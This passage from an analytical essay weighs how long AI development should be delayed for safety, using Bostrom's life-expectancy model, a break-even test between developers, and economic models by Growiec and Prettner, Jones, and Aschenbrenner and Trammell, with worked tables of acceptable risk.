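The average also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only a tenth of people received the treatment, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and launching would still be worthwhile under the model at a risk of up to 77 per cent. But the other nine-tenths would face that risk without gaining a longer life.

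Medicine may also be able to slow ageing without superintelligence, which would make a longer delay easier to accept. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than 10 years does at today's death rates. He thinks this scenario is more likely if AGI is still decades away.

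Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. If only existing people count, the best delay is just under 9 years, with a 32 per cent risk at launch and a life expectancy of 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16 per cent.

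The person-affecting view has serious arguments behind it. A couple who decide not to have children don't wrong the children they might have had, so it isn't obvious that people who never exist lose anything. Someone who holds this view can be entirely unselfish and care deeply about the eight billion people alive today. But many of those people would sacrifice a lot for humanity to continue after them, and a model that leaves out this wish doesn't fully represent their interests.

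### A break-even test

A simpler calculation can compare two developers directly. Suppose a faster developer has a certain chance of causing a catastrophe, and a slower one takes *D* years longer but has a lower chance. While people wait, they face a background risk of *m* a year. The slower developer does better if

(1 − its risk) × e^(−*mD*) > 1 − the faster developer's risk.

The left side is the chance of surviving both the wait and the slower developer's AI, and the right side is the chance of surviving the faster developer's AI. The test is simple arithmetic devised for this comparison and doesn't come from Bostrom or any economist. It assumes that AI, if it goes well, almost ends death from ageing and disease, so surviving until then is nearly all that matters.

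The two ethical views use different values of *m*. If only existing people matter, the background risk is that of ordinary death, which Bostrom puts at 2.5 per cent a year. About 12 per cent of people would therefore die during a five-year delay. If the faster developer's risk is 20 per cent, the slower developer's must be about 9 per cent or lower to make up for those deaths. If the faster developer's risk is only 10 per cent, a five-year wait can't be justified on this view, because more people would die during it than even a perfectly safe AI could save.

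If we count humanity's whole future, individual deaths hardly affect the result, and *m* is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. Nobody knows that chance. If it is 0.1 per cent, waiting five years is justified if doing so lowers the risk from AI from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the risk from AI would have to fall to about 5 per cent.

However, Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for a short delay. The 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population each year. His figure gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. The table therefore shows how low the slower developer's risk must be to justify the delay at each death rate.

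| Background risk a year | Faster developer's risk 10%, one-year delay | 10%, five-year delay | 20%, one-year delay | 20%, five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 7.7% | Impossible | 18.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.75% (current death rate) | 9.3% | 6.6% | 19.4% | 16.9% |
| 0.1% (assumed chance of existential disaster) | 9.9% | 9.5% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

At the current death rate of 0.75 per cent, a five-year wait can be worthwhile even for existing people who face a 10 per cent risk from faster development. That rate is too low for a delay of several decades, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. But for the delays of one to five years that a slower developer might cause, it is more accurate than 2.5 per cent.

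The required fall in risk is also smaller if AI would do less for people's health. Suppose it would extend the average remaining life to 60 years instead of 1,400. Even with Bostrom's death rate, a five-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 10 to about 7 per cent, because the people who died while waiting would lose much less, and the years everyone else lived during the wait would make up more of the total.

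Whether a delay passes the test can depend on the estimate of how fast research improves safety. If the faster developer's risk is 50 per cent, a one-year delay has to lower it by about 1.3 percentage points with Bostrom's death rate, but by only 0.4 points with the current one. If the risk falls by one point a year, as McAleese guesses, the delay fails with Bostrom's death rate and passes with the current one. If it falls much faster, as in Gan's main scenario, the delay passes easily with both.

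If one developer slows down, a rival may finish first, so the delay and the risks in this test must be measured for the whole world rather than for that developer.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Bostrom's case for accepting high risks is mainly about living longer. Economists have also asked how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures. Without AI that can do all work, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. With it, consumption might grow by 30 per cent a year, but AI might also immediately cause human extinction.

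The acceptable delay depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so even a rich person can always gain more. Above 1, extra consumption can't raise well-being past a fixed limit.

| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's calculation | The same, if today's consumption is 50 times the minimum |
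|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The middle column uses a discount rate of 3 per cent. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of people's choices find such values. They conclude that the planner would accept almost no risk and might refuse to develop the AI at all.

But that conclusion also depends on how they measure consumption. They express it as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. With risk aversion of 1.5, people are already 99.5 per cent of the way to the highest possible well-being, so AI could add almost nothing. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with today's consumption at 50 times the minimum, so AI could improve well-being more. The planner would then accept a risk of 8.8 per cent instead of 0.28 per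 cent. Risk aversion still makes a very large difference, but it doesn't rule out every serious risk.

The answer also changes if AI lengthens lives. The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he recalls his surprise that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. This is because a second car adds less to someone's life than the first, while an extra decade of good health may be worth nearly as much as the decade before it. The acceptable risk therefore depends more on whether AI would cure fatal diseases than on whether it would make people rich.

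Discounting also affects how much the future counts in these models. At 3 per cent a year, well-being a century from now has only about 5 per cent of the weight of well-being today. With risk aversion of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction, provided it did so at least 42 years after taking control. With risk aversion of 1.5, the minimum rises to 196 years. Without discounting, the planner would never accept certain extinction, because an endless future is worth more than any that ends.

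The planner may also be more careful than the people who actually decide. Growiec and Prettner suggest that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the choice, and that these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks. Changing who controls a developer could then matter even if everyone agreed about the danger. But a public developer would be more cautious only if its leaders were more risk-averse than a company's, and politicians who seek high office may not be more risk-averse.

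### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Jones asks how much people should spend on making AI safe, assuming that it arrives anyway. He starts from the value that US government agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3 per cent of Americans. People gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output, mainly by avoiding activities that might spread the disease. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

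In Jones's main scenario, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after 10 years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. This assumes people place no value on future generations. If they also count one future generation the size of today's population, the best share rises to 29.5 per cent.

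Jones then varies his assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best share averages 8.1 per cent of output, and it is at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of them. In the rest it is almost always zero, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. So even someone who cares only about people alive today has a reason to spend far more on AI safety, unless safety research hardly works.

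Suppose a year's delay in AI cost the average American $5,000 in lost income. Using the same value of life, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered that person's chance of death by more than 0.05 percentage points. This counts only the lost income, so the reduction would also have to make up for any deaths that earlier AI would have prevented.

Spending more on safety research can replace some of the delay, but probably not all of it. If it could replace all of it, a rich developer that spent heavily would be better than a slow one, because nobody would have to wait. But some safety work is hard to speed up. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns in Gan's model, and testing whether a system stays reliable for a year takes a year, whatever the budget.

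### Could faster growth be safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell give a reason to hurry that applies even to someone who cares mainly about future generations. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner first wrote alone in 2020, they suggest that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it has the technology to destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

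In their model, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, the yearly risk of extinction is proportional to

C^ε × x^β,

where C is consumption and x is the share of output that people consume instead of giving up for safety. The exponents ε and β set how strongly each one affects the risk. Growth raises C, so at first the world becomes more dangerous. But as people get richer, another car or holiday means less to them and staying alive means more, so they choose a lower x. Humanity survives in the long run only if x falls towards zero fast enough.

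*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth can then lower the total risk because it shortens the dangerous period, even though each year is more dangerous. Suppose the period ends when incomes have doubled. With growth of 2 per cent a year, this takes about 35 years, and a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent adds up to 6.7 per cent. With growth of 4 per cent, it takes about 17 years, and even a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent adds up to only 5.1 per cent.

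The argument doesn't show that faster AI development would be safer, because it applies only to state hazard, which builds up over time. Going faster doesn't reduce step hazard, the risk from the transition itself. The argument also assumes that a richer society chooses more safety. Companies and countries in a race may not, even if most of their people would like them to. If they don't, faster growth would make the world more dangerous without ending the perilous period.

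### Which disagreements are about ethics?

Evidence can't settle whether people who don't yet exist should count, how much less a year of happiness matters if it comes later, whether the old and ill deserve extra weight, or whether a majority of the world must consent before anyone takes the risk.

Other disagreements are factual, though the facts may be hard to establish. They include how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, how quickly research reduces that chance, whether AI could cure ageing, and how likely humanity is to destroy itself in some other way. Disagreements about risk aversion are partly factual and partly ethical. Economists can measure how much risk people take with their own money or health, but whether a government should be equally cautious about everyone's survival is an ethical question.

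The break-even test shows when the ethical disagreement matters. In this table, a developer keeps waiting as long as another year of safety research lowers the overall risk. The background risk is set at 2.5 per cent if only people alive today count, and at 0.1 per cent if future generations count too.

| Starting risk from AI | Risk falls each year by | Best delay, existing people only | Best delay, future generations too |
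|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 10% | None | 22 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 8 years |

In the first row, both groups would launch at once, because a year of research lowers the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, which is less than the risk the world faces from other dangers during that year. In the last row, both would wait for at least four years. In either situation, a developer would not need to settle the ethics to decide whether to wait a year.

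The ethical question matters most in the second row, where one group sees no reason to wait and the other would wait 22 years. Many AI researchers put the risk close to that row's 10 per cent, so this may be the disagreement governments face. The gap would narrow if we used the current death rate for existing people, because they too would gain from waiting several years. But during a 22-year delay, more than a billion people would die who might otherwise have lived to see what AI could do for them.
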